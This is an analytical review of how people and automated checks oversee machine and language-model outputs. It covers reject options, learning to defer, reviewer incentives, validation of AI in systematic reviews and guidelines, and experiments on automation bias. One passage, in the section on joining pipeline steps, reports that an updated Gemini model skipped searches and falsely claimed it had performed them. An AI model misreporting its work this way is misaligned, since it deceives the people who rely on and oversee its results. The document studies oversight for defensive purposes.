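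That proviso is the rule's main weakness. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that these probabilities are especially hard to estimate with deep neural networks. But the probabilities don't have to be exact. With a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. If the hospital has time for only 1,000 reviews, it can send the 1,000 least certain cases, which only requires ranking the cases correctly.

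*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two forms of uncertainty, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous if similar past cases had different outcomes, and novel if there were few similar cases. A confidence threshold can let novel cases through, as with the scans from an unfamiliar machine, so catching them requires a separate comparison with the training data.

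Chow's rule also assigns the same penalty to every case sent for review, although a reviewer may be much better at some kinds of case than others. Suppose the software is correct for 80% of patients with a missing oxygen reading and 80% of patients with a rare lung disease. Clinicians are correct for 98% of the first group, because they can look at the bedside monitor, but only 70% of the second. Routing by confidence sends both groups to the clinicians. Learning to defer, a method that Madras and colleagues explored in 2018, sends only the first group, because it also learns where people are more accurate than the software.

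Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. They need only a sample of the expert's decisions, not a description of how the expert thinks. The combined error count is hard to minimise directly, so they minimise a smoother substitute. They prove that the substitute is consistent, which means that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it also leads to the fewest errors. The hospital still needs cases with both the clinician's decision and the right answer, which selective labels can make hard to get.

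A third method, conformal prediction, attaches an error guarantee to the software's answers without requiring accurate probabilities. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses it to choose which cases to reject. The hospital takes, say, 99 past cases with known answers and scores each by how well the true answer fitted the software's prediction. For a new patient, the software keeps every possible answer that fits at least as well as the 90th best of the 99. If the new patient is like the old ones, her true answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the software keeps it 90% of the time. The system can act on an answer if it is the only one left, but if several remain, the case goes to a reviewer.

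The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint probabilities. A distribution shift breaks this assumption. Even without a shift, the guarantee covers only the average across all cases. Suppose a hospital chooses a method with a 10% error limit, and the software gives a single answer for 600 of 1,000 patients but keeps both "treat" and "do not treat" for the other 400. The 400 double answers always include the right one, so all 100 permitted misses can fall among the 600 patients whom nobody reviews. The error rate in that group would then be about 17%.

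### Whether the reviewer knows anything extra

None of these methods helps much if the reviewer has nothing to add. She can make worse decisions than the software overall and still know something it does not, so comparing their accuracy does not settle whether she has anything to add. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for such knowledge.

The test pairs patients whose recorded data are identical or nearly so. For each pair, a computer tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' decisions about the two patients. After going through every pair, it counts how many decisions match what happened, then repeats the whole process many times. If doctors use only the recorded data and otherwise guess, the swapped decisions should match about as many outcomes as the real ones. If the real decisions match more outcomes than almost all the swapped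 versions, the doctors must have been responding to something outside the data that also predicts the outcome.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals often use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, to help decide whom to admit. Doctors admitted 86% of these patients, although only about 42% turned out to need it. They admitted 99% of those who needed it and discharged 24% of those who did not. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been more accurate overall, with 98% of those who needed it admitted and 33% of those who did not discharged.

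The doctors nevertheless passed the test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, swapping the doctors' decisions would have made the result worse in 42 pairs and better in only two. No algorithm trained on the same nine facts could fully reproduce what the doctors knew. For example, a doctor can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score.

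The evidence that this knowledge exists is strong, but the knowledge affected the result in only 44 of the 1,000 pairs. In the formula's terms, the test shows that a reviewer could catch errors that better software would not fix from the same data, but not that her false reversal rate is low enough. Letting these doctors freely overrule the score might have brought back many unnecessary admissions. Adding a question about blood thinners to the form would keep part of their knowledge without giving them a veto. Alur and colleagues also warn that the test does not account for decisions that themselves change the outcome, and that doctors who fail it should not automatically lose their role, since there can be other reasons to want a person to decide.

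### Cheap checks and costly checks

The cost of a review, c, varies widely between outputs of the same pipeline. If extraction software gives the dose from a trial and cites the page and sentence it came from, a person can check it in a minute, and 200 trials take her less than four hours. But to check that the search missed no trial, she has to search again. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, makes this distinction for university mathematics, where some checks are quick and bounded while others take nearly as much skill as doing the work. A student can test a proposed solution by putting it back into the equation, but she has to understand the problem to decide whether the equation was the right one.

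Long free text is among the outputs that take the most work to check. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, discuss language models that summarise witness statements or intelligence for the police. Every sentence in such a summary can be true while the whole misleads, because the model left out a piece of evidence or gave another too much weight. A supervisor can only find this out by reading the original file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Passing a quick check may also be weak evidence that the rest of an output is sound. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which code that passed its automatic tests was often still unfit for use.

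Designers can make some checks quicker by having the software quote its source for each claim in a summary. The quotes help a reviewer verify those claims but don't help her find omissions. If a full check means redoing the work, reviewing every case saves no time, and the organisation has to choose between doing the work by hand and measuring the software's errors on a sample. It should budget for experts in either case, because a reviewer who could not write the summary herself is unlikely to notice what is missing from it.

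### Why better software can make review harder

A human check can add more errors than it corrects when the software is already accurate. If an upgrade cuts the software's error rate from 2% to 0.5%, a reviewer who checks all 10,000 cases as well as before now corrects 20 errors and adds about 100, because there are fewer errors for her to find and more correct results she could change by mistake.

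The reviewer's catch rate may also fall after the upgrade. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow*, drawing on earlier research, that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a larger share of them. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment in which Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed the recommendations blindly, while those whose AI was 75% accurate stayed more alert. If the reviewer's catch rate fell from 40% to 20%, she would correct 10 errors instead of 20.

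Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school argue that paying a reviewer to stay vigilant becomes more expensive as the software improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their work on this problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose a proper check takes effort that the reviewer values at 50p and raises her catch rate from zero to 50%, and her employer pays her a bonus for every case that ends up correct. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases, checking raises her chance of the bonus by five percentage points, so the bonus must be at least £10 to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 1% it must be £100, and at 0.1% it must be £1,000. The employer has to pay this bonus on nearly every case, because the software is nearly always right even if she doesn't check.

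Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any scheme that rewards only accuracy, including random spot checks and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers, the payment needed to keep people checking grows without limit as errors become rarer. For a simple bonus like the one above, the payment grows in proportion to one over the error rate. It might grow more slowly under other schemes.

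Their remedy is for the employer to make the software give a wrong answer in a known share of cases and pay the reviewer a bonus for each planted error she corrects. If errors are planted in 5% of cases and a check still costs 50p, a £20 bonus is enough, because checking gives her a 2.5% chance of earning it on any case. The employer pays an average of 50p per case however accurate the software becomes. Planting errors also lets the employer measure the catch rate, which few organisations know. The planted errors have to look like the software's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to spot them and ignore everything else. A hospital would also need to intercept any that the reviewer missed before they reached a patient.

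These results come from mathematical models in which reviewers care only about pay and effort. A nurse who knows the patient has other reasons to look carefully. Knowledge at Wharton warns that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but the models cannot establish this because they leave out such norms. The results are most convincing for people who label data or moderate content at a fixed price per item. An employer might also respond by choosing worse software. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans present a model in which an organisation that wants people to make an effort may invest less in making its AI reliable.

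Higher volume can also increase the number of errors even when the error rate falls. If a cheaper, better system handles 30,000 cases at an error rate of 1% instead of 10,000 at 2%, errors rise from 200 to 300. Reviewers who had time to check all 10,000 cases can check only a third of the 30,000 at the same depth in the same hours. If they pick cases at random and catch 40% of the errors in them, they would correct 40 errors and leave 260 uncorrected, up from 120 before.

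Naito argues that human reviewers will be overloaded wherever anyone can submit material and AI makes submissions easy to produce. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. Overloaded reviewers may still read every case, but less carefully. Naito cites research on patent examiners who had less time for each application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were less likely to be valid.

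How much this matters depends on where a pipeline's cases come from. Naito excludes hospitals with a fixed staff and caseload, and his model uses assumed growth rates. Counting errors alone can also mislead. If people would otherwise have handled the extra 20,000 cases with a 3% error rate, they would have made 600 errors, compared with the software's 200. If nobody would have handled those cases, the 200 extra errors have to be weighed against the benefit of 19,800 additional correct decisions.

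### Whether routing and automated checks solve the problem

People may not need to read everything. Software can settle the easy cases, other software can check its work, and reviewers can concentrate on the rest.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used online fact-checking to test routing in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements as true or false, with a bonus for correct answers. They could search the web and saw an estimate of the probability that each statement was true from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no web access. The researchers used the results to predict how well different divisions of labour between people and AI would perform.

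| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.8% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 75.1% |

A second experiment with new participants tested all of these arrangements except AI alone, and the results came within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Routing therefore beat both full automation and universal review, though by less than two points, and it saved people time on the easy statements. When the AI put the odds at 50-50, people were right 62% of the time. When its confidence was high, they did worse than if they had accepted its answer, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as most uncertain.

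People in this experiment gave the AI too little weight. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite problem, that people follow AI advice even when their own judgement would be better. Both problems can occur, on different tasks. Too much trust lowers the catch rate, and too little raises the false reversal rate. An organisation has to find out which problem it has, because training reviewers to be more sceptical would make things worse if they already trust the AI too little.

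The experiment also gave routing favourable conditions. The researchers had the right answer for every statement and used it to calibrate the AI's probabilities, so its confidence was reliable by design. A hospital can only calibrate on past patients, who may differ from future ones. The participants were members of the public, and experts with better information might help more on the uncertain cases.

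Automated cross-checks have a more modest record. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a language model, then had several models review them. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by a different developer's model raised the figure to 56.7%. This was not significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's strongest model, so the gain may have come from a more capable reviewer rather than a different perspective. The best pairing still missed more than 40% of the errors. The study is a single-author preprint, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

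Adding more models will not necessarily replace a human check. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues of over 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the more accurate models had more similar errors. Agreement between two strong models is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems.

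Naito objects more generally that software that checks other software must itself be checked. A person does not have to repeat every check to do this, because the hospital can measure the checker's catch rate and false alarms on a sample of cases with known answers, as it would for a human reviewer. If a cross-check removed 57% of the 200 errors in the example, 86 would remain, fewer than one in a hundred cases. A person who then reviewed everything at the old rates would correct 34 errors and introduce 99 new ones. A good automated check therefore weakens the argument for reviewing every output, but it can still help people choose which cases to review, such as those where the two models disagree.

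Neither method finds the errors that both models make with high confidence. In the routing example, 50 errors sit among the 9,000 cases that no reviewer sees. The hospital can estimate how many there are by taking a random 500 of those cases each month and having someone work out the right answers without seeing the software's. At the current error rate, the sample would contain about three errors. If the rate rose to 2%, it would contain about ten, enough to signal a problem. A rise from three to five could easily be chance, and the hospital would need several months of samples to tell.

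## Validation studies: which steps machines already do well

To place human reviewers sensibly, an organisation needs to know how often the software errs at each step. This evidence is unusually good for systematic reviews, which summarise all the research on one question. The team compiling a review follows a written procedure and records which papers it kept, which numbers it copied and how it rated each study, so researchers can give software the same papers and compare the answers. Clinical guidelines are based on these reviews, and researchers have tested parts of guideline-making in the same way.

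### otto-SR's four tests

Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and a large team built otto-SR, a workflow that screens papers with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and extracts data with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports separate tests of three steps, two of which compared the workflow with graduate-level researchers.

| Step | Material | otto-SR | Human researchers |
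|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 32,357 citations from 5 reviews | 96.7% sensitivity, 97.9% specificity | 81.7% sensitivity, 98.1% specificity |
| Extraction | 4,495 data points from 495 studies | 93.1% accuracy | 79.7% accuracy |
| Rating risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | Agreement of 0.74 to 0.98 | Not compared |

Sensitivity is the share of relevant papers that a screener keeps, and specificity is the share of irrelevant ones that it discards. If a search returned 10,000 papers, 100 of them relevant, a screener with otto-SR's rates would miss about 3 relevant papers and let through about 208 irrelevant ones. A screener with the human researchers' rates would miss about 18 and let through about 188. With otto-SR, the review would gain about 15 relevant papers, and someone would have to read about 20 more irrelevant ones.

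The scores depend on what the team counted as the right answer. For screening, it used the original review teams' decisions after they had read the full papers. If an original team had overlooked a relevant paper, keeping it counted as an error for otto-SR, which would make the software look slightly worse than it was. For extraction and bias ratings, the team used the original reviews' entries after blinded adjudication, in which people decide which entry is right without knowing whose answer they are judging. Published reviews need this correction. Simsa, Buts and colleagues (2026), in *Automating data extraction in meta-research*, cite research that found extraction errors in about two thirds of published meta-analyses, which pool several studies' results statistically. At 93.1% accuracy, otto-SR still got about 310 data points wrong, roughly six for every ten studies.

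In the fourth test, otto-SR reproduced and updated 12 reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews in health care, starting from 146,276 citations. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, although some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original searches. The median number of eligible studies it wrongly excluded per review was zero, but the spread around that median implies that a few reviews lost at least one. When the team recalculated the main results, two reviews gained a statistically significant effect, one that chance alone would rarely produce, and one review lost the significant effect it had originally reported.

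Two people had checked the screening and extraction outputs behind those calculations, so the three changes do not show what the software would have concluded alone. The project's first abstract, on the otto-SR web page *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, claimed that language models could conduct reviews "autonomously" and with "superhuman performance". The revised abstract drops both phrases and describes the human checks. The first version also gave the time for the work as two days, compared with about 12 work-years by traditional methods. A group that wanted equally trustworthy results would also have to allow for the checkers' time.

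The study is a preprint. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the team had not publicly released the tool as of 2026, so other groups could not yet try it on their own reviews.

### Screening, where misses stay hidden

Reviewers rarely notice a missing paper, so sensitivity matters most at this step. Several studies found lower sensitivity than the otto-SR tests did. In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) reran the searches behind 25 recent Cochrane reviews and had GPT-5 rank the 144,120 abstracts by how likely each was to qualify. A team that read only the top 15% would have found 425 of the 535 main study reports, or 79%. It would have had to read 89% of the abstracts to find all 535, and 96% to find every protocol, interim report and subgroup analysis as well. Sung and colleagues conclude that people still need to read every abstract.

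That follows if the goal is to miss nothing, but people miss papers too. The 79% is close to the 82% that the human researchers managed in the otto-SR tests, though the reviews and tasks differed. GPT-5 had to rank thousands of abstracts, while otto-SR made yes-or-no decisions on abstracts and then on full texts, so one result does not refute the other.

The choice of model matters a good deal. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* compared three older models on five reviews. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 kept at least 90% of the relevant papers in every review. Qwen 2.5 saved the most reading but kept only 77% of the relevant papers in the review where it did worst.

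A team can test a model on its own topic before trusting it, but the result may be imprecise. *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap* (Zou, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 93% sensitivity on a review of the drug carvedilol in liver disease. The software took 3 hours, against an estimated 62 hours of human reading. But few of the 703 papers were relevant, so the margin of error ran from 66% to 100%. If the software misses one of 14 relevant papers, the team can't tell from that test whether it usually misses one in fifty or one in four.

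Teams can also run several models and trust them only when they agree. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, propose doing this with three models from different families. People first screen 10–20% of the abstracts and settle their disagreements. The models then screen the same abstracts. If their unanimous decisions don't meet a preset standard, the team goes back to screening by hand. Otherwise, the team accepts every unanimous decision, and a person decides the rest.

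Across six datasets, the three models agreed on about four in five abstracts, ranging from 57% to 85%. In one set of 471 abstracts, they agreed on 402 and kept 98% of the relevant papers among those. A majority vote on all 471 kept 92%. The whole gain comes from setting aside the 69 contested abstracts, because a majority vote and a unanimous vote give the same answer whenever all three models agree. How well the full scheme works therefore depends on the people who decide those 69.

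Sometimes all the models make the same mistake. In another of the six datasets, they agreed on 106 abstracts but rejected 15% of the relevant papers among them. Under this scheme, no person would have seen those papers. The study used models from 2024 and earlier. Newer models may miss fewer papers, but stronger models also tend to share more of their mistakes.

### Extraction: copying facts and interpreting them

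Software extracts some kinds of data much better than others. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) tested three models in May and June 2024 on 36 studies behind the Japanese sepsis guidelines. The best, Claude 3 Sonnet, made no error in 92.4% of the cells for background data, such as study design and who took part. For outcomes such as deaths, the figure was 80.7%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 27.8%.

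Part of the gap between background and outcomes came from the scoring. A background cell passed if it captured about 80% of the information, while an outcome cell had to have the right numbers. The models' answers also varied between sessions. When the researchers repeated the extraction weeks later, only 65.6% of Claude 3 Sonnet's outcome cells were consistent. Most errors were omissions. Invented numbers, which are harder for a reviewer to spot, were relatively rare.

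Developers have since replaced all three models. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro* (2026), Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues had two newer models each extract 384 fields from eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients. Both models were fully right in 82% of all fields and 86% of outcome fields, at a total cost of $3.22. The paper reports that at least one model was right in 95.1% of fields, but the counts in its table add up to 339 fields, or 88.3%.

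A reviewer who checked only the fields where the two models disagreed would see the 26 in the table where their grades differ, which she could check in an hour or two. In another 43 fields, both models were wrong or both were incomplete. She would see those only if the models had made different mistakes, and the grades don't show how often they did.

Simsa and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 43 psychology papers. Accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 91.3% and was generally higher for facts stated outright in a paper than for facts a reader has to infer. The researchers prompted the models to answer "check" when unsure and to quote the passage behind each answer, and the quotations made the answers much quicker to inspect.

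*Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the same 536 papers about computer simulations of COVID-19, which makes progress easier to judge than comparing studies that use different papers and scoring. Mean accuracy rose only from 78% with GPT-4.1 to 82% with GPT-5. Both models did better on fields with a single correct choice than on fields that allowed several, such as a simulation's assumptions and limitations, which took more interpretation. The reference answers came from one human review, so some of the remaining "errors" may be reasonable differences of opinion.

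How a company packages a model can matter more than the model's generation. In *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, GPT-5's Deep Research mode extracted only 11% of the outcomes the researchers had specified. Agent mode did better on plainly reported facts but duplicated sample sizes and inferred illnesses.

Altammami and colleagues found the same divide in guideline work. GPT-4o correctly classified 93.5% of 385 entries from a database on genes and drug response. In another study they reviewed, models reached 77% accuracy overall but only 29–40% on complex items.

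An organisation should compare these figures with what its own staff achieve. Simsa and colleagues cite a prospective study in which people who extracted data with AI did no worse, within a set margin, than people working alone, and finished faster. There is now a good case for letting software extract facts that a paper states outright and having a person check the quoted passage. If a field needs interpretation, checking a quotation is not enough, and the reviewer should read the paper before seeing the software's answer.

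### Appraisal: agreement with experts varies widely

otto-SR's ratings of the risk of bias matched the adjudicated ones almost perfectly for randomised trials (0.98) and observational studies (0.95), and less well for studies of diagnostic tests (0.74). A score of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The measure, Gwet's AC2, can be high when nearly all studies get the same rating. A score of 0.98 is therefore impressive but does not prove that the software picks out the few badly flawed trials.

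Unlike rating a single study, rating a body of evidence under GRADE requires a guideline panel to compare studies and decide whether their results conflict enough to matter. The classifier that scored 0.31 at rating inconsistency dates from 2023 and was not a large language model. Altammami and colleagues also describe a 2025 machine-learning tool that reached 90% accuracy on the closely related question of heterogeneity, or how much results differ between studies. The two tools were scored on different measures, so they can't be ranked, but the 2023 score is poor evidence of what current software can do.

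More recent evidence weighs against asking a language model for a grade directly. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on clinical claims with known evidence grades. The models' stated grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical estimator that read the models' internal activity did better, with a median score of 71.8 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The internal activity therefore contained some information about evidence strength that the models' answers did not convey. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the biggest commercial systems. Even so, a pipeline that prints a model's own grade beside a recommendation should have test results to justify doing so.

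Software can apply the GRADE criteria as fixed rules to data from each trial. Altammami and colleagues describe APPRAISE-RS, which did this for 348 trials of treatments for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and produced recommendations for individual patients. Clinicians were fairly satisfied with the recommendations, but all 28 patients were simulated.

Language models have also rated finished guidelines, but too generously. AGREE II is a standard instrument for judging how well a panel developed and reported a guideline. In one study, GPT-4o scored 28 guidelines on average 12.5% higher than people did. In another, of 54 documents on day surgery, the gap ranged from 22 to 60 percentage points across the parts of the instrument. The models tended to credit guidelines with steps that the text did not mention, such as consulting the people affected.

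Subtracting 12.5 points from every score would correct the average but leave large errors on individual guidelines, because the model's scores mostly ranged from 31 points below the human scores to 56 points above them. The model cut the time per guideline from an hour and a half to under three minutes. Altammami and colleagues suggest using such scores to sort guidelines for human attention. A hospital that did so would also need to read some of the high-scoring guidelines, since weak ones with inflated scores would be among them.

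Software is much better suited to checking a guideline's logic. Once someone has translated a guideline into a formal language, a program can test every path through it. In the studies that Altammami and colleagues reviewed, such programs found contradictory recommendations, paths that led nowhere and overlapping medication schedules, which human reviewers often miss. Because the programs follow explicit rules, they give the same result each time. A person who knows the guideline still has to check that the translation is faithful, because the programs cannot.

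### Joining the steps

Good results on separate steps do not show that the whole pipeline works. After their successful screening test, Zou and colleagues had a language model draft the reviews. The titles and introductions were good, but the results sections contained wrong sample sizes and effect estimates, and sometimes findings that no study had reported. The model then interpreted these incorrect results in the discussion sections. Extracting the tables and figures separately beforehand did not help.

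The lack of integrated systems is clearest in living guidelines, which panels update as new evidence arrives instead of rewriting them every few years. Ismaila, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Automation Into Living Guideline Development*, screened 1,090 records and found only three eligible studies. Altammami and colleagues included 47 because they accepted tests of any single guideline task. Ismaila and colleagues required methods tied to living guidelines or the reviews that inform them. The oldest study, from 2009, described software that compared two versions of the British asthma guideline, carried over the unchanged parts and flagged new sentences for someone to encode. The other two focused on finding and synthesising new evidence. None of the three automated the writing of recommendations, and neither review found a validated pipeline for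 the whole process.

A validated pipeline can also change afterwards. During the work for *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), Google replaced Gemini 3.0 Pro with version 3.1. The older version had searched for papers capably, but the newer one consistently did not search and typically produced false reports that it had. A team that had tested the older version and kept the same instructions would have received those false reports. Teams therefore need to keep a set of papers with known answers and rerun the test whenever a supplier changes the model.

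Cochrane is preparing to test AI tools in reviews that are still in progress. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) describe the protocol in *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*. According to National Academies slides, researchers will randomly allocate the tools across 10 to 15 review updates, compare conventional, semi-automated and fully automated work, and drop tools that perform badly. This should be a fairer test than one on finished reviews, though an update still starts from a question that somebody has already answered.

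### Questions that nobody has reviewed

Researchers can score software only where they have an answer to compare it with, so most tests use finished reviews, in which experts have already decided which patients, treatments and outcomes count. In early 2020, a team reviewing steroids for COVID-19 would have had to decide whether "severe" meant needing oxygen, needing a ventilator or something else, and might have changed that definition after seeing what the first trials measured. otto-SR's Cochrane test came closer to the conditions of a new review, because the software found studies that the original reviews did not include, but it still used the original reviews' questions.

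Another problem with testing on published answers is that the papers, or the review itself, may be in a model's training data, and the model may reproduce memorized answers. Oami and colleagues checked for this by comparing open-access papers with paywalled ones, which are less likely to be in the training data. Claude 3 Sonnet did slightly worse on outcomes in open-access papers (78.6%) than in paywalled ones (83.6%), so memorizing the papers does not seem to have helped it much. This comparison does not rule out that a model has memorized a published review's tables.

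Developers can also fit their instructions to the test without meaning to. If someone tries twenty prompts on the same 500 papers and publishes the best score, some of that score is luck and will disappear on new papers. Developers can prevent this by setting the test papers aside before adjusting the prompt. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 229 validation studies covering 440 tasks and found no report of this safeguard in 99.8% of the tasks. Some researchers may have used it without mentioning it, but readers cannot tell which ones did. Cao, who led the otto-SR work, co-wrote the audit.

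Published accuracy figures can justify trying a tool on a new question, but they are a weak basis for relying on it. People on the team can first screen and extract data from a random sample of papers, as Hilkenmeier and colleagues propose for abstracts, and compare their answers with the software's. This takes the most work in big searches with few relevant papers, where software could save the most, because the sample has to be large to contain enough relevant papers.

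### From a wrong number to a wrong treatment

Accuracy figures usually give a wrong journal name the same weight as a wrong death count, though only the death count can change the advice. Suppose a meta-analysis pools five trials. In each of four small ones, 10 of 100 patients died with the drug and 10 of 100 without it. In the fifth, 80 of 1,000 died with the drug and 120 of 1,000 without it. Across all five trials, the drug lowers the death rate from 11.4% to 8.6%.

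If the software swaps the two death counts in the large trial, 18 of the 20 numbers are still right (90% accuracy), but the drug now appears to raise the death rate from 8.6% to 11.4%. If it instead miscounts by one death in each of two small trials, accuracy is again 90%, but the result hardly changes.

Oami and colleagues partly accounted for this by classing an outcome error as major if it could change a review's results. Simsa and colleagues cite research on published meta-analyses which found that extraction errors changed statistical significance in 7% of cases. Such a change doesn't necessarily affect patients, because a panel may not alter its advice and clinicians may not follow it. To measure harm, researchers would have to trace errors through the pooled result and the recommendation to the treatment that patients received. Altammami and colleagues found almost no evidence on clinical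 safety in the 47 studies they reviewed.

A review team can still focus its checking on the numbers that matter most. Software can recalculate the result with each trial left out in turn, and a person can then check the trials whose removal changes the conclusion. In the example, this would lead the reviewer to the large trial, where she would find the swapped counts. It would not help her find a trial that the search had missed.

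## Experiments on reviewers: how often people catch machine errors

An organisation that knows how often its software is wrong still has to find out how many of those errors its reviewers would correct. Researchers measure this by choosing cases with known answers and showing people machine advice that is sometimes wrong.

The main earlier summary of such work is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations tended to gain when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to lose when the AI was more accurate. According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that doctors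 working with AI outperformed neither the AI alone nor the better of the two.

These averages do not show the catch rate or the false reversal rate. To measure those, researchers have to separate the cases where the machine was right from those where it was wrong.

### Wrong advice for trained doctors

In the mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists first saw ten mammograms with correct suggestions, which made the system look credible, and then 40 more, 12 of them with wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they missed more than half of the errors.

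Doctors in a newer trial could more easily ignore the machine's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual reference sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

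Graders scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given partly faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 20. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with sound advice and 76.1% in the group with partly faulty advice.

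The last two figures cover all six cases, although the advice contained errors in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors with faulty advice named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors. That is much better than the radiologists did, but it doesn't measure how often the doctors caught errors, because some of them never looked at the advice. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

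Zwaan and colleagues object that the result is the ordinary effect of false information. A doctor who receives a mistaken laboratory report or a colleague's wrong opinion will also do worse, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial cannot rule this out, because all of its advice was attributed to ChatGPT. An older experiment partly supports the objection. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with advice written by human experts, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice led to worse diagnoses whether or not it was labelled as an AI's.

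Doctors who believe an AI's mistake might have believed the same mistake from a colleague. This doesn't reduce the harm to the patient, but it matters when a hospital chooses a remedy. If any confident falsehood misleads doctors, warning them about AI in particular will do little, and they need an independent way to check what they are told.

### The same mistake under two names

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated the effect of attributing a mark to an AI. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a wrong mark, which the teachers could revise. Some teachers read that an AI had given the mark and others that a colleague had. The mark was always 5 out of 10, which was too harsh in one version, where the work deserved an 8, and too generous in the other, where it deserved a 2. Silicon Canals points out that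 four of the five parts in the harsh version carried ticks, so a teacher could work out the right mark from the page alone.

When teachers thought a harsh mark came from an AI rather than a colleague, they corrected it less fully, and their revised marks ended up 22% further from the right one, according to Jang's report in the Korean newspaper *Herald Business*. They lowered a lenient mark by similar amounts whether they thought it came from an AI or a colleague. Teachers also rated the AI as more competent and responsible when it was harsh, and were sceptical of its ability, fairness and intentions when it was lenient, so they seem to have taken harshness as a sign of expertise.

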